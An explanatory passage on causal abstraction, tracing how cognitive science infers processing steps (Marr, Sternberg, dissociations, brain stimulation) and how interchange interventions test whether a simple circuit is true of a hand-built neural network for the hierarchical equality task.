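# Causal abstraction in cognitive science and neural network analysis

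## What is explained by a causal model of information processing?

Cognitive science studies how minds take in, store and use information. Many of its explanations are causal models, in which a few internal variables link what a person perceives to what the person does, and a rule computes each variable from others. A brain has far more parts than such a model has variables, so it is not obvious how the model could be true of the brain. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a causal model is true of a more detailed system. It compares the effect of changing a part of the model with the effect of changing the matching part of the system. Researchers apply the theory to brains and to artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind current language models.

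*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) opens with a thought experiment in which neuroscientists can record a person's brain activity in as much detail as they like during a task, and can alter that activity with perfect precision. Many philosophers and scientists, including Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor in the 1970s, have argued that these neuroscientists would still have a great deal of work to do before they could explain what the person thought and did. A complete recording would show what every cell did, but not which of those events amounted to recognising that two faces wore the same expression, or which could have gone differently without changing the person's answer.

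An information-processing explanation is meant to supply what the recording lacks. It describes the task as a series of computations over representations, which are internal states that stand for things, without mentioning cells.

### Marr's three levels

The standard account of how such a description relates to the physical brain comes from the neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982). Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, since feathers make sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. He proposed that understanding a machine that processes information requires understanding it at three levels, and he used a supermarket cash register as his example.

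The top level, which Marr called computational theory, covers what the machine does and why. A cash register, for example, adds rather than multiplies because shoppers expect a bill to meet four conditions that together define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price.

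The middle level is representation and algorithm, or how the machine performs the computation. A cash register might represent prices in Arabic numerals and add the rightmost digits first, carrying when a sum exceeds 9. The choice of numerals matters because Roman numerals are much harder to add.

The hardware is the lowest level. A child who adds two numbers from right to left may be using the same algorithm as a cash register, although the child has neurons and the register has wires and transistors.

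Marr held that the levels constrain each other only loosely, with a wide choice open at each, so different facts need explanations at different levels. The afterimage that follows staring at a light bulb is explained mostly by hardware. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations, and few people would accept an explanation of the flipping that never mentioned the two three-dimensional shapes that fit the drawing. Marr thought the top level was the most important of the three. The causal models in this report mostly belong to the middle level, because they are proposals about which algorithm a system uses.

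### Variables, rules and interventions

A causal model makes such a proposal exact. In the definition Geiger, Harding and Icard use, a model is a pair (**V**, **F**). **V** is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values. **F** contains a rule for each variable, which computes its value from some other variables. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, we can run the model forward by starting from the inputs and computing each later variable in turn.

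In the cash register example, two prices are inputs, the total is their sum, and the change due is the customer's payment minus the total. With prices of 3 and 4 and a payment of 20, the total is 7 and the change is 13.

An intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value, overriding the rule that normally sets it. Suppose a cash register adds two prices, 3 and 4, and subtracts the total from a payment of 20 to give 13 in change. If we intervene to fix the total at 10, the change becomes 10. The prices stay the same, because an intervention affects only the variable it fixes and those downstream, and every other rule still applies. Suppose the register also prints the total on a receipt. The printed figure matches the total and so carries the same information, but overwriting the printed figure leaves the change at 13, because only the total is used to calculate the change.

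Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt a view from the philosopher James Woodward and others that explaining an outcome means identifying what made a difference to it and being able to say what would have happened had things been otherwise. This is why interventions matter for explanation. We can use a causal model to calculate what would have happened.

An artificial neural network is a causal model too. It consists of layers of units, and each unit outputs a number, its activation. To compute that number, the unit multiplies the activations of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A unit with weights of 1 and −1 on two inputs, for example, computes

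H = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

so inputs of 3 and 1 give it an activation of 2. Training consists of adjusting the weights until the network's outputs are good enough. Each unit is a variable and its formula is its rule, which is all that the definition requires. An intervention is just as concrete: a researcher sets H to 0 while the inputs stay at 3 and 1, and the later layers compute their values from the 0.

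Researchers already have the access to neural networks that the thought experiment imagines for brains. They can read and set every activation exactly, limited only by computing resources. The network itself also gives them a complete and correct causal model from the start. They can use it to work out what would happen if any unit were different, but nobody would accept a printout of its weights as an explanation of how the network solves a task. They want a high-level model that has few variables, each with a meaning, and that is true of the low-level model made of units and weights.

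### The hierarchical equality task

One small task serves as the example throughout this report. A participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation, where the relation is either "same" or "different". Two diamonds and two smiling faces call for a yes. So do a diamond with a square and a smiling face with a frowning one, since both pairs show difference. Two diamonds and a mixed pair of faces call for a no. For experiments on networks, Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe each object by a list of four numbers and define the correct answer as

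T(**x**) = ((**x**₁ == **x**₂) == (**x**₃ == **x**₄)),

where "==" is true when its two sides are equal and false otherwise.

The psychologist David Premack introduced the task in 1983. Animals and small children usually get a version called relational match-to-sample, in which they choose between pairs. They should pick XX over YZ after seeing AA, and YZ over XX after seeing AB. No object from the sample appears in either choice, so they can't solve the task by matching objects. This distinguishes it from the simpler task of picking A over B after seeing A, which honeybees, pigeons and macaques can all do.

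The best evidence that animals can match relations comes from chimpanzees that have learned symbols. Thompson, Rattermann and Oden write in *Perception and Judgment of Abstract Same-Different* that neither humans nor chimpanzees match relations before they have had some exposure to language or a comparable system of tokens. In *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*, Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997) compared four chimpanzees that already knew tokens for "same" and "different" with a fifth that did not. They rewarded every choice on the relational trials, right or wrong, so the animals could not learn the rule from the rewards. Christie and Gentner (2014) report in *Language Helps Children Succeed on a Classic Analogy Task* that all four chimpanzees that knew the tokens reached 75% correct, in as few as 32 trials, while the fifth still had not done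 so after well over a hundred. Thompson, Oden and Boysen credit the experience with tokens, not language as such. The experiment tested only five animals, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Christie and Gentner mention a 2011 study in which 6 of 28 baboons passed, though only after 15,400 to 32,100 trials. Geiger, Harding and Icard's statement that other primates have not shown success is therefore slightly too strong.

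Children also need help. Christie and Gentner showed preschoolers a card with two identical shapes and asked which of two other cards matched it. They varied the help the children got before or during the task. The table gives the share of correct choices, where guessing would give 50%.

| Age | No help | Practice with feedback | Training on the words "same" and "different" | A made-up word for the sample card |
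|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 55% | 50% | 53% | 65% |
| 3 years | 56% | 56% | 69% | 71% |
| 4 years | 65% | not tested | not tested | 79% |

In the last condition, the experimenter called the sample card "a truffet" and asked which of the others was also a truffet. Christie and Gentner think that a shared name prompts children to compare the cards, and that comparing them helps children notice the relation. Each group had only 13 to 18 children, and the advantage of the word-trained 3-year-olds over untrained ones fell just short of statistical significance.

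The design is also flawed because every sample card showed two identical shapes, so a child who liked identical pairs could have answered every trial correctly without comparing any relations. Hochmann and colleagues raised this point in 2017, and when they used samples of both identical and different pairs, children succeeded only at about five and a half. Shivaram, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Language in Forming the Concepts Same and Different*, tested 4-year-olds on both kinds of sample without training or feedback. The children chose correctly 68% of the time in one experiment and 72% in another. Shivaram and colleagues suspect that children succeeded at a younger age because the shapes were simple and familiar and the layout was tidy. In the second experiment, children who used "same" or "different" in both of their explanations were right 98% of the time, compared with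 58% for children who used neither word. The first experiment showed only a weak trend in that direction, and some children passed without using either word.

After seeing many pairs of identical items, babies as young as three months look longer at a new pair whose items differ. Shivaram and colleagues interpret this as a real but fleeting grasp of one relation, which falls well short of matching one relation to another.

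Psychologists care about the task because a relation between relations is the simplest case of analogy, and because of an old argument that an animal or child who passes tests of sameness must have something like a symbol for "same" in its head. In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) object that bees can learn simple tests of sameness and newborns are sensitive to it, so the argument would attribute symbols to nearly everyone and would not explain why some versions of the task are so hard. They also trained ordinary neural networks with no built-in symbolic operations, and these networks solved the hierarchical task for objects that were not in their training data.

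### The proposed circuit

How might someone who passes be doing it? The obvious proposal is to check whether the first two objects are the same, check whether the second two are the same, and then check whether those two results agree. Geiger, Harding and Icard write this down as a causal model with four inputs, A1 to A4, each of which is 0 or 1:

- B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and 0 otherwise.
- B2 is 1 if A3 equals A4, and 0 otherwise.
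- C is 1 if B1 equals B2, and 0 otherwise.

In the first pair, 1 stands for a diamond and 0 for a square. In the second, 1 stands for a smiling face and 0 for a frowning one. Two diamonds followed by a frowning and a smiling face give the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1. B1 is 1, B2 is 0, and C is 0 because the relations differ. An intervention then holds B2 at 1.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
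| Normal run | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 held at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A4 changed to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Holding B2 at 1 changes the answer to yes, even though the faces still differ. In the last row, the answer is yes without intervention because a second frowning face replaces the smiling one. If a child solves the task this way, something in her brain should have the same role as B2, and altering it should change her answer as in the second row.

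Her answers alone cannot establish that. A rival circuit could pair the inputs crosswise, checking whether A1 equals A3, then whether A2 equals A4, then whether those two results agree. For 1, 1, 0, 1 the first two checks give 0 and 1, so the answer is again no. The two circuits agree on all sixteen possible inputs, but no variable in the rival records whether the two faces match. Testing a wider range of objects would rule out this rival, because for a circle and a square followed by a circle and a triangle, the correct answer is yes and the crosswise circuit gives no. But other rivals would pass that test, and a long enough list of stored answers would pass any finite test of behaviour. So psychologists who study children and researchers who study networks both need to explain what makes it true that a brain or a network runs this circuit, and not merely that it gives the same answers.

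## How do psychology and neuroscience infer the steps between stimulus and response?

Two circuits that give the same answers may still take different amounts of time or fail in different ways when a part breaks. Psychologists and neuroscientists use these differences to infer what happens between a stimulus and a response. They change the stimulus and time the response, study people with brain injuries, or change brain activity themselves. All three are interventions, although changing the stimulus acts only on the inputs, and researchers don't choose where an injury occurs.

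### Timing a search through memory

The psychologist Saul Sternberg described an experiment on reaction times in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966). Eight students saw lists of one to six different digits, one digit at a time. About two seconds after each list, a test digit appeared, and the student pulled one lever if it had been on the list and another if it had not. Sternberg varied the length of the list at random from trial to trial so that fatigue, for example, would not mainly affect responses to the long lists.

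The students almost never made mistakes, but they took longer when the list was longer. With *s* digits in memory, the mean reaction time in milliseconds (thousandths of a second) was close to

RT = 397.2 + 37.9*s*,

which comes to about 435 for one digit and 625 for six. In a second experiment, six other students used the same set of one, two or four digits for a long run of trials, and each extra digit added 38.3 milliseconds. Corbin and Marquer (2008), in *Effect of a simple experimental control*, quote a range of 35 to 45 from a paper that Sternberg wrote in 1975.

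Sternberg proposed that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one after another, at about 38 milliseconds per comparison. Seeing the digit, moving the hand and anything else that does not depend on the length of the list take up the other 397 milliseconds. People say digit names to themselves only about a quarter as fast, so the comparison cannot be done by silent naming.

Sternberg concluded that the search runs to the end of the list even after it finds a match. If it stopped at the match, a "yes" answer would need (*s* + 1)/2 comparisons on average, or 3.5 for a list of six, and the line for "yes" answers would rise half as steeply as the line for "no" answers. In the second experiment the two lines rose almost equally steeply. In the first, the slopes differed by 9.6 milliseconds per digit, but mostly because "yes" answers to one-digit lists were unusually fast. Sternberg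 pointed out that pausing after every comparison to check for a match might take more time than stopping early would save.

The mean times show that some internal process takes longer when there is more to search. They are weaker evidence that it compares the digits one at a time, because people might compare the test digit with the whole list at once. Sternberg could exclude one version of this alternative, in which the comparisons run independently and the response waits for the slowest. Longer lists would then take longer, but the increase has a mathematical limit, which the "no" answers exceeded. He could not exclude a version in which all the comparisons share a fixed capacity, so that each runs at half speed when there are twice as many, because the total time then also rises in a straight line.

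### Effects that add and effects that interact

In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders tried to time a mental step by subtraction. He compared reaction times on two tasks, one of which seemed to need an extra step, and took the difference as the duration of that step. This only works if the extra step leaves the others unchanged, which Donders had to assume. In *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), Sternberg proposed a method that avoids this assumption by keeping the same task and making parts of it harder.

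Suppose people see a digit and say a digit's name. Identifying a clear digit takes 60 milliseconds, and covering the digit with stray dots doubles that. Everything else takes 390 milliseconds if people must say the digit's own name, and 490 if they must say the name of a different digit. A night without sleep doubles the identification time and changes nothing else. These invented numbers give the following reaction times.

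| | Clear digit | Dotted digit | Cost of the dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, own name | 450 | 510 | 60 |
| Rested, different name | 550 | 610 | 60 |
| Sleepless, own name | 510 | 630 | 120 |

The top two rows make a two-by-two table in which the dots cost 60 milliseconds under either naming rule. The dots lengthen one stage, the odd naming rule lengthens another, and the reaction time is the sum of the two. In symbols, if factor F affects only stage A and factor G affects only stage B, then

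RT = T_A(F) + T_B(G),

and changing F from F₁ to F₂ adds T_A(F₂) − T_A(F₁) whatever the value of G. The effects of the two factors are additive.

The first and third rows make another two-by-two table, in which the delay caused by the dots doubles. The dots and the lost sleep both act on identification, so each increases the other's effect, which is called an interaction. An experimenter sees only the reaction times and so reasons in the opposite direction, inferring separate stages from additive effects and a shared stage from an interaction.

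In 1982, Andries Sanders and colleagues ran an experiment that Sternberg (2001) analyses in detail in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*. Sixteen people named the digits 2 to 5, with and without extra dots, after a normal night and after a night awake in the laboratory. They used either the ordinary names or an odd naming rule under which, for example, a 2 called for "three" and a 5 for "two". The dots and the naming rule had additive effects to within a few milliseconds, and so did the naming rule and sleep loss. But sleep loss slowed responses by 98 milliseconds when the digits had dots and by only 17 when they did not. Sternberg concludes that a sleepless person is slower to identify a digit but no slower to choose what to say.

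Researchers who compared sleepless people across a range of tasks had concluded that sleepiness impairs all thinking. Sternberg replies that every task may include a perceptual step, in which case a purely perceptual problem would show up in all of them. Sanders's participants also sometimes failed to respond, and the results for these missing responses are slightly less clear than those for reaction times, since the dots and the naming rule may have interacted a little in their effect on missing responses.

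Neither inference is conclusive. Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, acknowledges that additive effects support separate stages but do not imply them. "Cascade" models, in which a later process starts on partial results before an earlier one has finished, can also produce almost additive effects. In 1993, Sternberg and Seth Roberts compared rival models on five sets of data, using the spread of reaction times as well as the means, and rejected all but the stage model. Sternberg also notes that every known rival that produces additive effects contains distinct processes that different factors influence. So additivity is better evidence that a task has separately changeable parts than that those parts run one after another.

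Tom Stafford and Kevin Gurney claimed in 2011 to have found an exception. They simulated people naming the ink colour of a printed colour word, and reported that the faintness of the ink and the clash between ink and word had additive effects on a single process. If the effects were additive, a clashing word would add the same time at every strength of colour. When Sternberg checked the simulation's output, the added time ranged from 1.00 to 1.77 units. Sternberg was defending his own method, but the output supports his objection.

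Two factors can also interact without affecting a shared stage, as the hierarchical equality task illustrates. Suppose a child needs 300 milliseconds to check whether a pair matches, or 400 if the pictures are blurred. If she checks the pairs in turn, blurring one pair adds 100 milliseconds and blurring both adds 200. If she checks both pairs at once and waits for the slower check, blurring one pair or both adds 100. The two blurs then interact, although each affects only its own check. In *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method*, Schweickert (1978) used a method for scheduling projects to work out what to expect when some processes run at the same time. He showed that such interactions have a simple form, from which researchers can partly recover the order of the steps.

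### When injury separates two abilities

Brain damage changes a system from the inside. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on a man known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy, and removed much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, on both sides. Afterwards H.M. could still repeat a short string of digits, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. In 1970 Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described the opposite pattern in K.F., who had damaged the left side of his brain in a motorcycle accident. He could reliably repeat only one or two spoken digits, but he learned lists of words about as well as other people.

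Such a pair of cases is called a double dissociation. H.M.'s case alone would not show much, because forming a lasting memory might be harder than repeating digits, and any damage might affect the harder task first. K.F.'s case makes that explanation unlikely, since he failed at the task H.M. could do.

The two cases also provide evidence about which variables depend on which. A common view at the time was that information passes through a short-term store on its way to a long-term one. If so, disabling the short-term store should also ruin long-term learning, and K.F. should not have been able to learn his lists. The two cases fit better with a model in which what a person hears sets two variables separately, one controlling immediate repetition and the other controlling later recall. On this model, K.F.'s accident disabled the variable for immediate repetition, and H.M.'s surgery disabled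 the one for later recall. However, K.F. did better with digits he read than with digits he heard. His accident may therefore have disabled only a store for speech sounds, and some other short-term store may still have passed information to his long-term memory.

A more general objection is that a single system can produce a double dissociation. Suppose one setting in the brain controls how firmly a person holds on to a rule. If the setting is too low, the person loses track of the rule when distracted. If it is too high, the person can't switch to a new rule when asked. A patient with the low setting will fail a test of resisting distraction but pass a test of switching, and a patient with the high setting will do the reverse, although both tests depend on the same setting. Sternberg cites a 1988 analysis in which John Dunn and Kim Kirsner conclude that a double dissociation rules out a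 single process only under further assumptions about how processes relate to tasks. Researchers can rarely be confident of those assumptions, because that relation is what they are trying to find out.

Studies of artificial networks have produced conflicting evidence on whether a double dissociation implies separate modules. David Plaut reported in 1995 that damage to a network without separate modules could produce a double dissociation. John Bullinaria and Nick Chater replied the same year that this happens only in fairly small networks. Brains are large, so if Bullinaria and Chater are right, the objection that double dissociations can arise without separate modules is weaker for brains. But damage may not affect brains the way it affects those networks.

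Sternberg prefers to look for the same pattern within one task. He calls two processes modules if each can be changed without changing the other, and his clearest example is a rat experiment that Roberts published in 1981. Ten rats learned that pressing a lever could bring food a fixed time after a light or a sound came on. On trials without food, they pressed fastest at about the time the food usually came. Moving that time from 20 to 40 seconds delayed the peak by 20 seconds and left its height almost unchanged. Raising the share of trials with food from 20% to 80% raised the peak by 42 presses per minute and hardly changed its timing. This is good evidence that one process times the food and another sets how hard the rat works. It does not depend on a theory of two different tasks. Each measure also responded to one of the factors, so it was sensitive enough to make it informative that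 the other factor had almost no effect.

### Changing brain activity directly

Most human neuroscience relies on recordings. A scanner may show that a region becomes more active whenever people do a task, but the task may not need that activity. According to Sternberg, a neuron is more likely to have a part in the task if it fires on every trial, between the stimulus and the response, and hardly ever at other times. Brain scans usually average over many trials, so the activity they show may have occurred on only some of them. Sternberg says that even the best recording shows only a correlation, and that researchers avoid this problem when they measure how a lesion or a magnetic pulse through the skull affects behaviour.

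Experiments in which monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots is moving show the difference. Neurons in brain area MT each respond best to one direction of motion. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome passed a weak current through small groups of these neurons, and the monkeys more often reported the direction that the neurons preferred. The dots had not changed, so the change in the neurons must have caused the change in the answers. This stimulation is the closest neuroscience comes to holding B2 at 1 in the equality circuit.

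Neurons in another area, LIP, fire increasingly strongly as a monkey decides, and many researchers thought the decision took place there. Leor Katz and colleagues tested this in 2016 by temporarily silencing each area with a drug. Silencing MT made the monkeys much worse at the task, but silencing LIP had no measurable effect on their decisions, even though recordings alone had made LIP look at least as important as MT. The result doesn't prove that LIP normally does nothing, because other areas may have taken over while it was silent, and interventions on brains can mislead in other ways.

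Researchers can also combine brain stimulation with the additive-factor method. For example, they can stimulate an area while people name clear digits and digits with dots on them. If the stimulation slows people much more on the dotted digits, it probably affects identification. Simply comparing performance with and without stimulation would show only that the area matters somewhere in the task.

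### What would complete the explanation?

Philosophers disagree about whether Sternberg's model of memory scanning, even if entirely correct, would explain why response time rises linearly with the number of memorized items, or would only begin to explain it.

Robert Cummins, in *Functional Analysis* (1975), argued that science explains a complex capacity by analysing it into simpler ones and describing how they are organised. A factory can build a car because each worker on the assembly line can do one small job and the jobs happen in the right order. The analysis explains more if the simple capacities are much less sophisticated than the one they make up, and of a different kind. Sternberg's model does well by this standard. It breaks down the task of recognising a digit from a list into forming an image of the test digit, comparing two digits, noting a match, and moving on to the next.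 A complete explanation would continue until the remaining capacities were simple enough for physiology to explain.

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) bases causal explanation on what would have happened if things had been different, so it needs a strict definition of an intervention. To test whether X causes Y, an intervention must set X independently of X's usual causes, must not affect Y except through X, and must not be correlated with anything else that affects Y. Moving a barometer's needle by hand meets these conditions and does not change the weather, so the needle's position does not cause storms, however well it predicts them. Sternberg's random choice of list length also meets the conditions, or nearly does. For Woodward, a relation is explanatory if it continues to hold under at least some interventions of this kind. The equation for reaction time is therefore a modest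 explanation, because it predicts how long the response would have taken with a different list. The scanning model is a better one because it also predicts what would happen if each comparison were slower, or if the search stopped at the first match. Such an explanation can always be improved by extending it to correctly predict the effects of more changes.

In *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience* (2011), Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argue that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism, omitting the parts that carry out its steps. To complete the explanation of the straight line, neuroscientists would have to find what stores the digits and what compares them, and show why a comparison takes about 38 milliseconds. They would need only those details of the cells that affect the result. The argument for this view is that a model could predict reaction times perfectly and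 still be false, because its steps correspond to nothing in the brain. This is a real danger, since shared-capacity search predicts the same straight line.

Daniel Weiskopf accepts that a model can predict well and still be false. But in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2011), he argues that a psychological model can describe real causal structure even if its components do not correspond to separate parts of the brain. For example, scattered cells that also have other functions might carry out the comparison step. If experiments confirm that the step occurs and affects the response as the model predicts, the explanation is complete as psychology, and the neural details belong to a different explanation. In *Mechanism or Bust?* (2017), Lawrence Shapiro also defends the independence of functional explanation, but without relying on the familiar point that very different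 physical systems could carry out the same function.

Anna-Mari Rusanen and Otto Lappi go further in *On Computational Explanations* (2016). They hold that some computational explanations describe formal dependencies, which are not causal. A person can't be sure that 7 is missing from a list without ruling out every digit on it, and no experiment on brains could overturn this fact about lists. An explanation of this kind would be complete once it showed what the task requires and why. It could explain why longer lists require more checks, but not why the time rises in a straight line as the list grows or why the search continues after a match, because those facts depend on how people do the task. Geiger and colleagues hold that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation, and note that Piccinini, too, denies this. So the sides in the dispute over whether computational explanation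 is causal are not quite the same as the sides in the dispute over mechanisms.

Richmond, in *How Computation Explains*, argues that none of this depends on whether the brain is really a computer. Engineers can model a traffic jam with the equations for fluids without believing that traffic is a fluid. In the same way, Richmond says, cognitive scientists borrow tools from computing to describe how causes in the brain lead from inputs to behaviour. Algorithms are useful because they spell out the steps in between, and researchers already know a good deal about how many steps an algorithm needs and how that number grows with the input. If the scanning model gets the causal structure right at the level of detail a scientist's question requires, a theory of what makes something a computer would not improve the explanation.

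Richmond still needs a way to rule out arbitrary matches between a model and a brain, and he relies on what neuroscientists already know. For example, a model of memory might treat the strengths of connections between neurons as its stored values, which would be a mistake if those strengths turned out to have little to do with memory. Scientists do judge models this way in practice, and it works well when they agree about which parts of the brain matter. When they disagree, they need a more exact account of what makes a step in the model correspond to events in the brain.

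## When is a simple causal model true of a more detailed system?

According to the theory of causal abstraction, a high-level model is true of a low-level model if it correctly predicts what happens both when nobody interferes with the low-level model's parts and when someone does.

### Two routes to the same result

Suppose the cash register from earlier, with prices of 3 and 4 and a payment of 20, stores the total as a tens digit and a ones digit, while our high-level model has a single variable for the total. We fix the stored digits at 1 and 0, let the register run, and translate its final state into the high-level variables, which gives a total of 10 and change of 10. We could instead translate the intervention into "fix the total at 10" and then run the high-level model, which gives the same result. If both procedures give the same result for every intervention we can translate, the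 high-level model is true of the register.

In symbols, let L be the low-level model, H the high-level model and *i* an intervention on L. Write L_i for the low-level model after the intervention, and Run(L_i) for the values that all its variables then take. We need a function τ that translates low-level values into high-level values, and a function ω that translates low-level interventions into high-level ones. The condition is

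τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention *i* that ω translates. Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so the condition covers ordinary behaviour too. Some low-level states and interventions may have no translation, but every high-level state and every high-level intervention under consideration must be the translation of something. Otherwise parts of H would go untested.

Paul Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this condition in 2017 and called it exact transformation. In 2019 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable corresponds to its own group of low-level variables. The idea of grouping variables this way goes back at least to Herbert Simon and Albert Ando in 1961. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to variables spread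 over overlapping sets of units, which are common in trained networks.

Constructive abstraction has three requirements:

1. Each high-level variable X has a group of low-level variables, and no two groups overlap. Low-level variables outside every group are ignored.
2. For each X, a map π_X turns the values of the group into a value of X. The map may be undefined for some values of the group, but it must reach every value of X.
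3. The functions τ and ω that we get by combining these maps satisfy the condition above.

Only interventions that set whole groups of variables can be translated into the simple model. In the register, the group for the total contains both digits, and π(tens, ones) = 10 × tens + ones. Setting just the tens digit to 1 does not fix the total, which still depends on the ones digit. With prices of 3 and 4, the total would be 17.

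Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that every simplification of this kind combines three operations: dropping variables, merging each group of variables into one, and merging values that don't need to be distinguished. They illustrate the last with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, because it would have pecked at a scarlet target too. A better model merges all the shades of red into the single value "red".

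### A network built by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard designed a small network by hand so that the equality circuit, with its variables B1, B2 and C, would be a constructive abstraction of it. The network has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, which we can take to be 0 or 1. They feed a first hidden layer of four units:

H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  
H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)  
H₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)  
H₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

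At most one of H₁ and H₂ is above zero, so their sum is the size of the difference between the first two inputs. Call this sum d₁₂ = |x₁ − x₂|, and let d₃₄ = |x₃ − x₄| be the sum of H₃ and H₄. Each is 0 if its pair matches and 1 if it does not. A second hidden layer computes

K₁ = max(0, d₁₂ − d₃₄)  
K₂ = max(0, d₃₄ − d₁₂)  
K₃ = d₁₂  
K₄ = d₃₄

and the output unit combines these four numbers:

Y = max(0, K₁ + K₂ − 0.99K₃ − 0.99K₄) = max(0, |d₁₂ − d₃₄| − 0.99(d₁₂ + d₃₄)).

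An output of 0 means "yes, the relations are the same", and anything above 0 means "no".

| First pair | Second pair | d₁₂ | d₃₄ | Sum before applying max | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | Yes |

Geiger, Harding and Icard print the last two output weights as +0.99, not −0.99. This must be a misprint, since a plus sign would make the output 1.98 in the bottom row, and the network's answer would be "no" when both pairs differ. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the theory paper, describes a larger network of the same design with a formula that subtracts these terms.

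If the inputs were only 0 and 1, |d₁₂ − d₃₄| would be enough, but the subtraction matters when there are more kinds of object. Suppose a circle is 0, a square is 1 and a triangle is 3. If the first pair is a circle and a square, and the second is a circle and a triangle, then d₁₂ is 1 and d₃₄ is 3, so |d₁₂ − d₃₄| is 2 and would wrongly give "no". Subtracting 0.99 × 4 brings the sum below zero, which correctly gives "yes".

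To show that the equality circuit is a constructive abstraction of this network, we match A1 to A4 with the four inputs, B1 with the group {H₁, H₂}, B2 with {H₃, H₄}, and C with Y. Nothing in the circuit matches the second hidden layer, so we ignore it. B1 is 1 when H₁ and H₂ are equal, B2 is 1 when H₃ and H₄ are equal, and C is 1 when Y is 0. H₁ and H₂ depend only on the first pair of inputs, and H₃ and H₄ only on the second pair. The output depends only on d₁₂ and d₃₄. The table therefore covers every case, whether the hidden activations come from the inputs or from an intervention, as long as each group's activations are ones that some input could produce.

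That last proviso is necessary because a researcher could set H₁ and H₂ both to 1, even though no input does. They would then be equal, so B1 would count as 1, and if the second pair matched, the circuit would give "yes". But the network would compute d₁₂ = 2 and output 0.02, which means "no". The map for B1 must therefore be undefined at (1, 1). Beckers and Halpern's original definition required each map to cover every value of its group, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues dropped that requirement.

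### Interchange interventions

Researchers can avoid impossible activations by using values from another run of the same network. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input, the base, while setting some internal part to the value it takes on another input, the source. They do the same with the high-level model and compare the results.

The base input is 1, 1, 0, 1 and the source input is 0, 1, 0, 0. We copy H₁ and H₂ from the source run into the base run in the network, and we do the same with B1 in the circuit.

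| | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ | H₄ | Y | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base, with the copied values | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the swap, d₁₂ and d₃₄ are both 1, and the network's output falls from 0.01 to 0, which changes the answer from "no" to "yes", as in the circuit. The swap transferred the information that the first pair differed, and the rest of the network combined this with the base's second pair. The swap did not just copy the source's answer, since both ordinary runs gave "no".

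We can also build the maps from ordinary runs. For each input, we record a group's activations and label them with the value the high-level variable takes on that input. If two inputs produce the same activations but require different labels, no map exists and the abstraction fails. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built their maps this way for the larger network, in which a pair of numbers represents each of three shapes. With 81 possible inputs, setting both B1 and B2 from separate sources gives 81³, or 531,441, combinations. They checked by computer that the network and the circuit agreed on all of them.

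### Why matching behaviour is not enough

The crosswise circuit from earlier matches the hand-built network's behaviour on all sixteen inputs. But its first variable, which records whether A1 equals A3, is 1 for the input (0, 0, 0, 0) and 0 for the input (0, 0, 1, 1). Every hidden unit is 0 on both inputs, so no group of hidden units can correspond to that variable. The crosswise circuit is therefore not a constructive abstraction of the network.

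Behaviour alone corresponds to a causal model with two variables, in which the input causes the output. Such a model can be a true abstraction of a network, but it leaves out everything between input and output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues make this point about LIME, a popular method from 2016 that explains a network's answer by fitting a simpler model to its answers on similar inputs. LIME gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave identically, however different they are inside. Its developers present this as an advantage, and it is one for a user who has no access to the network's internals. But it means we cannot use LIME to determine which of two circuits with the same behaviour a network runs.

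### Variables spread across several units

In the hand-built network, each high-level variable has its own units. Trained networks are usually less tidy, with several variables sharing the same units. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate this with a model that computes "and": its output is 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Two intermediate units store the inputs in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees:

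Y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂  
Y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

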